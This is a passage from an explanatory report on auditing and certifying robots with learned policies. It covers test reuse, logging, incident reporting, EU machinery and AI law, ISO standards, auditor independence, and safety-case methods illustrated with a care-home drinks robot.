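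After a policy changes, old test results remain useful to the extent that the change doesn't affect what they depend on. A fixed arm's braking distance depends on its speed, motors, brakes and load, so it stays roughly the same under a new policy that keeps the same speed limit and postures. A humanoid's stopping time also depends on its posture when the stop command arrives, which may differ if the new policy walks differently. Spills depend on nearly every part of the robot's behaviour and surroundings, so old results about them are the hardest to reuse.

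An auditor can give old trials partial weight. Suppose the previous version completed 300 deliveries without a spill, and the auditor counts each as half a trial of the new version. The old deliveries then count as 150 trials, and another 150 spill-free deliveries by the new version would support a spill rate below about 1%. However, the weight of one half is a judgement, and if retraining has introduced a new fault, the old trials would not show it. For severe harm, it is safer to start from zero, as Curcio and colleagues did after each retraining. Old trials are more useful for choosing what to test, because every scene that once caused a failure belongs in the next audit.

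Some changes are unannounced, so monitoring data should also be able to trigger an audit. If 5% of normal deliveries set off an alarm, 12 or more alarms in 100 deliveries would justify an inspection, because that many would occur by chance in only about one in 230 batches of that size. The operator should first measure the usual rate on site, because a true rate of 10% would produce 12 or more alarms quite often. A sudden drop in alarms also warrants a check, since the camera may be dirty or the monitor may have stopped working. One serious injury, or one near miss that could have caused such an injury, should be enough to suspend the task.

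### What a robot has to record

After an accident, investigators need to establish what the robot detected, what it tried to do and who or what gave the command. The log should contain, on one common clock:

- camera images and other sensor data, including the detected positions of people;
- the instruction, and every command from a remote control or a person who took over;
- the movements the policy planned, the commands the motors received and the movements that followed;
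- the monitor's scores, thresholds, alarms and fallback actions;
- the versions of the policy and safety software, the load, and recent repairs or changes of settings.

Many policies choose their movements partly at random, so replaying the recorded images through the same policy may produce a different movement. The log should therefore include the planned movement or the random numbers used to choose it. Comparing planned and executed movements also helps to distinguish a bad decision from a mechanical fault.

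Video takes up most of the log storage. Three cameras recording at 5 megabits per second produce a total of 6.75 gigabytes an hour, so a robot that works 20 hours a day fills a one-terabyte drive in about a week. The robot can keep the minutes around each alarm, detected collision or emergency stop and overwrite the rest, which also limits how much of a family's life it stores. A soft collision may go undetected, so people nearby need a button that saves the recording.

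From January 2027, the European machinery regulation requires machines to keep records of interventions and new safety software versions for five years. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. The mother in Xiangyang was still asking for records nine months after the accident, so a year would have been long enough. But the regulation reserves these records for showing authorities that the machine conforms, so it gives an injured family no right to see them. The one-year duty covers the safety system's decisions, so it may leave out the learned policy's choices if the manufacturer treats the policy as separate.

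### Incident reports for robots and for automated cars

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required manufacturers and operators of automated cars to report certain crashes. The order applies if an automated driving or advanced driver assistance system was active within 30 seconds before the crash. Under the 2025 version, companies have five days to report the most serious cases, such as those in which somebody dies or goes to hospital. The agency publishes much of the data.

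The order also makes it an offence to leave out important facts. Cruise's first reports on the San Francisco crash did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a civil penalty of 1.5 million dollars for the omission. By then, the crash had led it to recall the software on all 950 of its robotaxis to change how they respond after a collision.

The United States appears to have no equivalent for robots. Employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours, whatever machine was involved. These rules don't cover less serious injuries or near misses, and they don't require the employer to identify which version of the policy the robot was running. Makers of consumer products must report defects that could create a substantial hazard, but a company may not consider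 one odd movement a defect.

The public therefore learns about robot incidents largely by chance. Yang and colleagues mention a Unitree H1 that lost control during a test in July 2025 and damaged equipment. They also cite a lawsuit in which a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleged that its humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture a skull. Volunteer collections such as the AI Incident Database gather such cases from the press, which favours dramatic videos over frequent minor failures such as spilled cups.

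A reporting system for robots could cover the same kinds of events as the car order, plus falls, dropped loads and failures to detect a person. Each report should name the policy version and the operating domain, so that other owners can tell whether their robots share the problem. Manufacturers would also have to report operating hours, because ten injuries in 10,000 hours is a much higher rate than ten in 10 million. They would report hours behind barriers and hours among people separately.

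## Laws, standards and who carries out the audit

In most cases, the company that builds a robot also decides whether it is safe enough to sell. This will remain so in the European Union after 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006. The European Parliament's summary of the law lists six categories of product that will require third-party assessment, a check by a body independent of the maker. Four are conventional equipment such as vehicle lifts. The other two are machine-learning parts with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions, whether sold separately or built into a machine. A learned policy that performs the robot's task but no safety function may therefore reach the market without any outside check.

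### Which parts need an outside assessor

The European Union regulation provides three routes to the market:

- For the six compulsory categories, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.
- For a second list, which includes circular saws and devices that detect people, the manufacturer may do the assessment itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are technical standards that the EU has recognised as a way of complying with the law.
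- For all other machines, the manufacturer does the assessment itself.

Suppose a hotel robot carries cups of tea using a learned policy, and a separate learned detector stops it when a guest comes too close. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Under this definition, only the detector has a safety function, even though the policy largely determines whether the robot spills tea on the guest.

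Whether a learned policy counts as part of a protective measure depends on the design. In the Siemens work cell, software had to bring the humanoid to a balanced standstill. If a learned walking policy does the balancing, it is part of the protective measure. The same is true if the manufacturer relies on the policy to keep the robot away from people. A manufacturer can avoid outside assessment by leaving every safety function to conventional parts. This is often good engineering, because there are established methods for assessing parts such as light curtains. But it leaves hazards that no separate part controls, such as scalds, without an independent check.

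Even an outside assessor may examine only a small part of the robot. The assessment of a machine with a built-in learning system covers only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). An assessor could approve the hotel robot's detector without watching the robot carry a cup. The notified body's number would then appear after the CE mark, the maker's sign that a product meets EU law, and a buyer could easily mistake that number for approval of the whole robot.

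The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A cup robot sold only to families might count as such an appliance, but one built for hotels would not.

The European Commission can add a category to the compulsory list if it presents a serious potential risk and meets one further condition, such as uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. That condition fits learned policies well, but accident data may not show that a category needs to be added. *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, describes a study of accidents with high-risk machinery that concentrates on workplaces. The researchers could not include the European Injury Database, which also covers accidents elsewhere, because its data were incompatible. A study of this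 kind would miss accidents involving the public, such as a child being kicked at a robot show.

### What counts as passing

The regulation sets no maximum failure rate. A machine passes if it meets the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, and the manufacturer must follow the legal order of protective measures in meeting them. If the state of the art does not allow a machine to meet every objective in the annex, the design must come as close as possible. This allowance matters for requirements that sound absolute, such as the rule that nothing a machine holds may fall, because every gripper eventually drops something.

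For the cup robot, the manufacturer would have to decide whether, say, one drop in 1,000 deliveries is close enough. It records its reasoning in a technical file, signs a declaration that the robot conforms and attaches the CE mark. Nobody outside the company has to agree with the figure before the first sale, but authorities can demand the file later, and they can order a robot off the market if it proves dangerous despite meeting the requirements.

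Standards usually make such decisions easier. When a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, authorities assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's minutes record a review of about 670 existing standards for use under the new regulation, and concerns that these standards only partly cover its requirements on AI.

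Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear. To limit their liability, manufacturers should also consider the state of science and technology. For a learned robot, that arguably includes testing under changed conditions and searching for failures. A manufacturer that had tested its robot only 20 times, in one kitchen, would find that hard to defend after an accident.

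### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

Developers train most learned models, fix their weights and install them before the product is sold. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is disputed whether the term covers these frozen models. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* points out that the regulation also avoids the word AI and refers instead to various combinations of autonomous and self-learning machinery.

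Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, argues that frozen models belong in the two machine-learning categories because their behaviour evolved during training and the risk comes from a machine having learned it. Its example is a frozen neural network that monitors factory equipment and reacts to new patterns. Intertek also notes that the vast majority of AI systems in use are frozen, so excluding them would leave the two categories almost empty. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in this reading.

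The wording of Annex III suggests that self-evolving behaviour means behaviour that changes after sale, which would exclude a model with fixed weights. The annex requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during the machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. It also refers to a machine's "learning phase" when it prohibits dangerous changes to the settings or rules.

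Intertek's reading fits the purpose of the law better. The policies that Li and colleagues tested failed more often once the camera had moved, even though nobody had changed their weights. A frozen person detector can fail in the same way. The dispute decides who must check it:

| Part of the robot | If frozen models count as self-evolving | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy that only carries cups | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
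| Frozen person detector built in by the robot's maker | Notified body | Manufacturer |
| Frozen person detector sold separately | Notified body | Manufacturer if harmonised standards cover everything relevant, otherwise notified body |
| Person detector that keeps learning in use | Notified body | Notified body |

Two other duties apply only to machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. These machines must stay within a defined task and movement space and keep records of their safety decisions for a year. If frozen models do not count as self-evolving, neither duty applies to most learned robots.

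The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation that could clarify the term. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had published chapters on four topics by 11 November 2026, including cybersecurity and vibration, but the editorial group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The guide will not be binding, so the courts may have to decide. Until then, a cautious manufacturer would have a notified body assess a person detector with frozen weights, since an unnecessary assessment probably costs less than a recall.

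### When an update makes someone the manufacturer

Under the regulation, a person or company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the conformity assessment. A modification is substantial only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody changes the machine physically or digitally after it has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
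3. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or further measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Suppose a hotel pays a software company to retrain its cup robot for faster deliveries. If the faster robot needs another laser scanner connected to its safety controller, the modification is substantial. If the robot merely spills three times as often under the new policy, the risk has increased, but the robot may not need any new protective device. The modification would then not be substantial, even though the old test results no longer describe the robot.

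Updates that the manufacturer planned from the start also fall outside the definition, however much they change the robot's behaviour. The manufacturer remains responsible for them, because the risk assessment has to cover the machine's whole lifetime, including planned digital changes. It is hard to see how an assessment made before the first sale could cover a policy that nobody has trained yet.

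Private users who modify a robot for their own use do not take on the manufacturer's duties, so a family could install a policy from the internet without having to assess it. Importers and distributors, however, count as the manufacturer if they change a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who installed the hotel's retrained policy could therefore have to assess the robot even if the hotel would not. Guidance on substantial modification was still being prepared in April 2026, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report by CECE, the European construction equipment association.

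Updates are also awkward for notified bodies. Their type-examination certificates, which approve a design, last up to five years. If a company updated its learned person detector every month, the detector would go through 60 versions in five years. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about changes that may affect conformity, but it first has to recognise them.

### The July 2026 change to the AI Act

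The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places duties on the providers of high-risk systems. Originally, these duties were to apply directly to machinery, among other product groups, so a maker of machines with high-risk AI would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union changed this with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The AI Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are laws it adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and the member states' governments. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists what they must reflect, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation,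 monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They could therefore partly fill the gap in incident reporting for robots in Europe.

In the meantime, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that AI in a machine meets the Machinery Regulation. They cannot do this until the standards exist, and delays to the standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the regulation's essential safety requirements apply in full even without harmonised standards.

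Industry wanted the change so that companies would not have to assess the same product twice. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a digital industry trade association, puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized firm at up to €600,000 in the first year. More than 50 business associations had signed a joint letter to lawmakers. Ten governments, including Germany's and France's, had also asked the EU to clarify how the two laws overlap, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*.

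The €600,000 is an upper estimate and applies only to firms whose machines contain high-risk AI. The trade union federation industriAll Europe asked whether any evidence showed that the earlier arrangement burdened manufacturers disproportionately. Avoiding duplicate assessments is still reasonable, as long as the remaining assessment is thorough.

In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record that could establish the cause. They accept that the AI Act's standards provide a bridge until 2028, but argue that a standard cannot create a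 protection that the law doesn't require.

The two-year gap is a less convincing objection to moving machinery. The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties for other products, such as lifts, to 2 August 2028, so machinery would probably have had to wait even if it had not been moved. Moving it does add the risk that the delegated acts arrive late or omit something.

Ståhl and Romani also warn against narrowing the term "safety component" further, which could exclude systems such as the forklift's brake. The definition adopted in July still covers parts intended to prevent or reduce risks and parts whose failure endangers people. It would cover the brake, and perhaps even a policy that carries hot tea. But a safety component is high-risk only if the product also requires third-party assessment. If frozen models are not self-evolving, the new requirements might therefore never apply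 to a robot with a frozen person detector.

industriAll Europe sees the change as part of a longer trend. It says that negotiators cut the categories with third-party assessment from 25 to six when they wrote the Machinery Regulation. The remaining 19 match the number of categories on the second list, where a manufacturer still needs a notified body if it does not fully apply suitable standards. The reduction is therefore smaller than it sounds.

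### ISO standards and the places they cover

International standards describe in more detail how to make a robot safe. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was published in a new edition in 2025. One part covers the robot itself and the other covers its use in a complete installation. The new standards for service robots and for robots that have to balance are unfinished. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a September 2026 guide, which reported that none of five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots had been published.

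| Standard | Robots covered | Setting | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Industrial workplaces | Published |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots | Personal and commercial use, but not industrial or medical | Final draft awaiting approval; the 2014 edition remains in force |
| ISO 25785-1 | Mobile robots that need active control to stay upright | Workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access | Not published; earlier a committee draft |

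Which safety standard applies depends on where the robot works. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers a humanoid in a closed stockroom but not in a shop full of customers, where ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is more suitable. In a hospital, the choice of standard depends on whether the humanoid's work counts as medical. Delivering clean sheets probably does not, but helping a patient to walk might.

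This division is reasonable, but a general-purpose robot can move from one setting to another within a minute. A manufacturer that wants to sell one humanoid for both stockrooms and shop floors has to consider both standards, and should state in the robot's operating domain which setting each set of evidence covers.

ISO 25785-1 also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that an operator steers by remote control at a show, even if the show were in a suitable workplace. ISO's descriptions of the two drafts do not mention learned policies, so the standards will probably not settle how many trials a policy needs.

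Another disagreement concerns robots that work without fences. ISO is revising ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery. According to the European Commission's minutes, the draft would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocking guards are impractical, but France considers this incompatible with the Machinery Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. Meeting participants agreed that the draft needed improvement but disagreed about whether guards should be the only acceptable solution.

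### The United States and China

The United States has no general requirement for an independent body to assess a robot's safety before sale. Federal workplace law requires employers to protect their staff from serious hazards but has no specific standard for robots. Many manufacturers follow ISO standards or their American versions because customers and insurers expect them to.

Agility wants to keep this approach. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has recommended voluntary, industry-led standards and safety frameworks instead of binding regulation, according to Le Fil Robotique. She wants them to build on existing work at ISO and two American bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and ASTM. One argument for voluntary standards is that engineers with operating experience can revise them as they learn, whereas a law written too early might require the wrong test. Agility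 also has a commercial interest in helping to shape the rules for its own product.

Voluntary standards work best when the buyer has bargaining power. A carmaker can insist on a robot that meets ISO 10218, but a family has little such power, and a bystander is not part of the sale.

In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that they would cover areas including testing, capability grading and safety governance. The plan would also standardise a system of unique identifiers for humanoids, which could help investigators link an accident to a particular robot and its maker. Xinhua's report does not mention compulsory third-party assessment, so it is unclear who would apply the tests or whether a robot that failed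 them could still be sold.

### An audit of robots that clean hospital ventilation

Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) show how legal duties can become checks on a learned robot. Their paper, *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, develops an audit framework for robots that use reinforcement learning for autonomous control and applies it to robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals.

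Lucaj and colleagues started with obligations in the AI Act, including risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. They translated these into audit criteria and working practices that cover the system from development to use. They also had to take account of the Machinery Regulation and rules specific to the field. The table gives invented examples of how such duties could become questions about a duct-cleaning robot.

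| Duty | Audit question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Can the robot get stuck, damage a duct or release dust into a ward? | Trials in real ducts of different shapes |
| Human oversight | Can an operator who cannot see the robot notice a problem and stop it? | Timed stops from the control station |
| Monitoring after sale | Who hears about a failure, and who can suspend the robot? | Logs and named contacts at each company |

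The framework addresses three difficulties. Results from simulation may not carry over to a real duct, where dust might change how the wheels grip. The policy is opaque, as learned policies generally are. Responsibility is spread over several parties. For example, the developer may hold the training records, the cleaning company the operating logs and the hospital the reports of damage. An auditor who deals with only one of them would miss some of the evidence.

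Lucaj and colleagues found that auditing that begins early supports both compliance and improvements to the robot. This is plausible because a developer can easily add a missing log or stop function during design but may have to rebuild a finished robot to do the same. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from a pilot audit of the vision module in GARMI, a research robot for the care of older people. The project had studied the robot's ethical implications in depth, but its records on data and models were too limited for an audit of the whole system.

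The hospital audit also showed that existing methods are incomplete. Most are for software and for models trained on labelled examples, and Lucaj and colleagues conclude that these methods are insufficient for robots whose compliance evidence comes from simulation. An auditor can usually test software by running the actual product on stored data, but a robot's movements change what it meets next, so its auditor also needs trials in real ducts.

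The framework implements duties that have not applied directly to machinery since the July 2026 change. It is still useful, because the delegated acts must reflect all three duties above, and a manufacturer can prepare for them now. The case offers less guidance for robots that work among people, such as the hotel robot, which would meet bystanders all day, because a robot inside a duct rarely meets one.

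### The auditor's independence, access and competence

The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fee, so an assessor known for failing products may lose customers. EU law counters this with rules on independence. In 2025, the notified bodies for machinery agreed that assessors of safety parts that use machine learning must also meet four provisions of the AI Act. These require an assessor to be independent of the provider, to have had no role in designing the system or advising on it, and to be competent, with enough expert staff of its own.

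It is uncertain whether the AI-specific part of this will survive. The notified bodies adopted their position before the July 2026 change, and the delegated acts need not reflect the four provisions. The Machinery Regulation's general rules on independence and competence do not guarantee that an assessor understands reinforcement learning. The AI Act has a new list of codes that show which kinds of AI an assessor is qualified to check. It includes codes for image processing and for systems that learn from their environment, but none for machinery as a product group.

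Authorities may request a machine's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance, but the regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, which does not cover a policy's weights. The same code can run a safe set of weights or a dangerous one. Authorities can also demand any other information needed to demonstrate conformity, and for a robot with a learned policy, test records will usually be more informative than the code.

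An auditor can learn a lot without seeing the weights. In the procedure of Sakano and colleagues, for example, a regulator scores recorded runs. But the result depends on who chooses the runs. Suppose the cup robot always spills in one kitchen out of ten. A manufacturer that selects ten test kitchens can leave out the bad ones, even unintentionally. An auditor who selects ten at random has a 65% chance of including at least one bad kitchen, and a 96% chance with 30. The auditor should choose the kitchens after the manufacturer has frozen the policy, so that nobody can train the robot for the test.

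Notified bodies usually don't assess advertising. They have agreed that sales literature is not part of the technical file, so they don't have to check even whether its noise figures match those in the manual. They are unlikely to object if a brochure promises more than the robot's tests support.

Few assessors are likely to have all the necessary skills. An assessor used to testing light curtains can measure a stopping time but may accept 20 trials without a failure as proof that a policy is safe. A machine-learning specialist would probably ask for more trials but might not know that a humanoid can fall when its power goes off. An audit team therefore needs both, along with someone who knows the place where the robot will work.

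## Combining audit, documentation and restrictions in one safety argument

An audit team has to explain why its test results, the limits on the robot's use and the instructions for its users together make the robot safe enough. Each measure depends on the others. A failure rate from an audit applies only to conditions like those in the tests, so the limits have to keep the robot within those conditions. The team needs test results to decide where the limits should lie, and it needs both the results and the limits to write the instructions.

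A safety argument, also called a safety case, puts these dependencies in writing. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects the two, and the assumptions behind that reasoning. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) stresses that the argument has to be about outcomes. Test reports therefore need an accompanying explanation of why a robot with those results is unlikely to scald anyone.

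Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence, context and assumptions. Lines connect each claim to whatever supports it, so a claim without evidence is easy to spot.

### AMLAS, for the learned component

The University of York has published two methods for building such arguments. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers only the learned component. AMLAS has six stages, each of which ends by producing part of the argument: defining the component's role in the safety of the whole system, turning that role into measurable requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it.

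The second stage turns the component's safety requirements into requirements for the model. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing has to identify the pedestrians there. The model must therefore draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. AMLAS records the correctness of the component's safety requirements as an assumption. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency brake for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

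AMLAS is mainly for models that learn offline from labelled examples. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning and tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle and several risky zones. A separate verification team planned tests that the developers could not see in advance, including 250 trials that began 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle.

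| | Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random trials | Verifiers, 500 random trials | Verifiers, 250 trials near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in risky zones | At most 20 | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle met its requirements in general but not near the obstacle, and recommend returning to the data stage. The figures for reaching the destination support neither conclusion well. The 95% interval for 60.2% of 1,000 trials runs from 57% to 63%, so the developers had not established a rate of at least 60%. The interval for the trials near the obstacle runs from 51% to 64%, so that shortfall could be due to chance. The limit on time in risky zones applies to every mission, and many missions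 could have exceeded 20 steps even though the average was 16. The clearest warning is the rise to 23.5 steps, which only the hidden tests revealed.

The printed formulas also mistakenly swap the codes for reaching the destination and hitting the obstacle, so one of them, as written, requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest the team ran the right check, but a reviewer has to catch such errors.

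Physical robots are still rare among published applications. Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat their study on one. They also cite a safety case for a learned component of the QCar, a model car. That safety case used three of the AMLAS stages after developers had built the component. For models that follow instructions, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) presents a partial safety case for SimLingo, which turns camera images and instructions into driving actions. The paper has one pattern of argument for rejecting unsuitable instructions and another for accepting adequate ones. A robot that serves drinks needs both arguments, because refusing water to a thirsty person can also do harm.

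### SACE, for the whole robot

York's other method, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the complete system in eight stages, from defining the operating domain to verifying the finished robot. SACE divides the main claim into two parts, that the robot is safe inside its operating domain and that it remains safe if it leaves.

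The developer has to describe the domain in enough detail to account for the robot's sensors. For an office delivery robot, listing "doors" is not enough, because a laser scanner may not detect a translucent one. The developer must then show that the robot recognises the domain's boundary when it approaches from either side, when it leaves and when it returns. Recognition can come too late, be mistaken or last too long. A robot that keeps changing its assessment of whether it is inside the domain could stop and start in a doorway, in front of somebody with a walking frame. To prevent this, it can treat itself as outside the domain for a minimum time after each exit.

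SACE also requires a minimum-risk strategy, a plan for what the robot does once it is outside its defined operating context. The robot could hand control to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that a driver may need around 35 seconds to regain stable control of an automated car's steering. A carer who is helping someone out of bed may take much longer to reach a robot.

The method covers only work before deployment, and it assumes somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that the method also gives little guidance on covering the range of scenarios in simulation. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE to trains. The guidance presents its office robot example as a series of short illustrations, so robot makers have no complete example to copy.

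### UL 4600, for checking the argument

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging a safety argument, whereas engineers use the York methods to build one. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It lists topics that the argument must address, such as risk analysis, testing, maintenance and encounters with pedestrians. It sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*.

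The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) used road vehicles as its concrete example. UL also suggests using it in mining, agriculture and maintenance. The maker of an indoor robot could borrow many of the standard's topics but would have to add others for gripping objects and handing them to people.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600 also requires companies to keep checking the argument after release, using data from robots in service. According to *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), one use of safety performance indicators is to check whether the assumptions in the safety case are true.

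### An argument for a care-home robot

Suppose a care home wants a wheeled robot with one arm to fetch drinks for residents, about 200 times a day. A delivery fails if the robot spills a drink on someone, bumps into someone or hands over the wrong drink. A wrong drink can be dangerous for a resident who can safely swallow only thickened liquids.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim identify the software version, the tasks, the operating domain and the acceptable risk. For this robot, the claim might be: "Running policy version 4, with an operating domain of lidded drinks in the dining room and lounge by day, the robot fails in at most 2 of every 1,000 deliveries." That limit covers all deliveries, including any that take the robot outside its domain. Four further claims support it:

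| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain, at most 1 delivery in 1,000 fails | An audit of 3,000 deliveries without a failure | The test rooms, people and drinks resemble those in the home |
| The robot rarely works outside the domain | Tests of the geofence, the fixed drinks menu and a gripper that fits only lidded cups | The robot estimates its position correctly |
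| A monitor stops the robot if it leaves the domain | Trials in which testers push it across the boundary or dim the lights | The monitor still works when the policy fails |
| Staff can deal with the remaining failures | Training records and practice with spills and wrong drinks | Temporary staff receive the training too |

By the rule of three, the audit is just large enough to support its claim. The third column lists what the care home has to maintain. For example, if a new chef introduces a different thickener, the first assumption may no longer hold, even though nobody has changed the robot.

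### How much each measure contributes

The total failure rate depends on how often the robot works outside its domain:

total = (1 − q) × p_in + q × p_out

Here q is the share of deliveries outside the domain, p_in is the failure rate inside it and p_out is the failure rate outside. Suppose p_in is 0.001, p_out is 0.1 and the robot initially has neither a geofence nor a monitor, so that q is 0.05. Staff might send it to bedrooms, for instance, or let it run at night. The total is then

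0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00095 + 0.005 = 0.00595

or about 6 failures in 1,000 deliveries. Five of the six come from the 50 deliveries outside the domain. The home can now compare possible improvements, each made on its own:

| Change | Calculation | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.0060 |
| Retraining halves the failure rate inside the domain | 0.95 × 0.0005 + 0.05 × 0.1 | 0.0055 |
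| A warning halves use outside the domain | 0.975 × 0.001 + 0.025 × 0.1 | 0.0035 |
| A monitor safely stops 90% of deliveries outside the domain | 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.1 | 0.0015 |
| Enforcement cuts use outside the domain to 0.1% | 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.1 | 0.0011 |

At first, improving the policy's performance inside the domain hardly reduces the total, which would still be 0.005 even if the policy never failed there. Reducing q by one percentage point would prevent about as many failures as eliminating all failures inside the domain.

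The warning helps considerably in this example but still leaves the total above the limit of 0.002. Assuming that it halves q is optimistic, because people often ignore instructions. The staff who obey the warning may also be the ones who were already careful. If the deliveries they give up would have failed 5% of the time, and those that continue fail 15% of the time, the total is 0.975 × 0.001 + 0.025 × 0.15, or about 0.0047.

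Enforcement also makes the unknown p_out matter much less. Auditors mostly test a robot where its maker intends it to work, so they may have no good estimate of how often it fails elsewhere. If every delivery outside the domain fails, the total is still just below 0.002 when q is 0.001, but it rises to about 0.051 when q is 0.05. The home therefore needs good evidence for q, and showing that it is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 deliveries without an exit.

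Documentation is still necessary once the restrictions are enforced. At a failure rate of 0.0011 per delivery and 200 deliveries a day, staff should expect about three failures every two weeks. They need to know this to decide which drinks the robot may carry and which residents should receive drinks only from a person.

### One blind camera

The calculation assumes that the safeguards work equally well in every delivery. Suppose the robot uses a single camera to recognise people and drinks, estimate its position for the geofence, and supply images to the monitor. If steam from the dishwasher fogs the lens, the policy can no longer detect the resident's hand, the geofence receives a position in the wrong room, and the monitor receives the same useless images.

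An engineer might estimate that the policy, the geofence and the monitor each fail in 1 of 100 deliveries. Multiplying the rates gives 1 in a million for all three failing at once:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

This estimate is valid only if the failures are independent. If fog disables all three in 1 of 1,000 deliveries, the joint failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the estimate. If each of those deliveries ends in a spill or a collision, the total failure rate under enforcement rises from 0.0011 to about 0.0021, which exceeds the limit in the main claim.

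When nobody knows how the failures are related, the only safe upper limit on how often they all happen together is the smallest of the individual rates, here 1 in 100. Bensalem and colleagues also derive limits without assuming independence, but for a robot that is unsafe if any one of three layers fails. If each layer works 99% of the time, all three work together at least 97% of the time, because 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97. Shared failures are less harmful than separate ones in that arrangement because they affect the same deliveries instead of different ones. They are the main danger for backups, where harm occurs only if every safeguard fails.

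A shared model can have the same effect as a shared camera. Bensalem and colleagues warn that if one language model underlies several layers, a single fault in it may disable them all. If the drinks robot's policy mistakes a thin drink for a thickened one, a monitor built on the same model could easily make the same mistake. Using different models helps only partly, because their training data overlap. An early error can also change the inputs that later stages rely on, as Yang and colleagues note. For example, a sound geofence will still act wrongly if it is given a false position.

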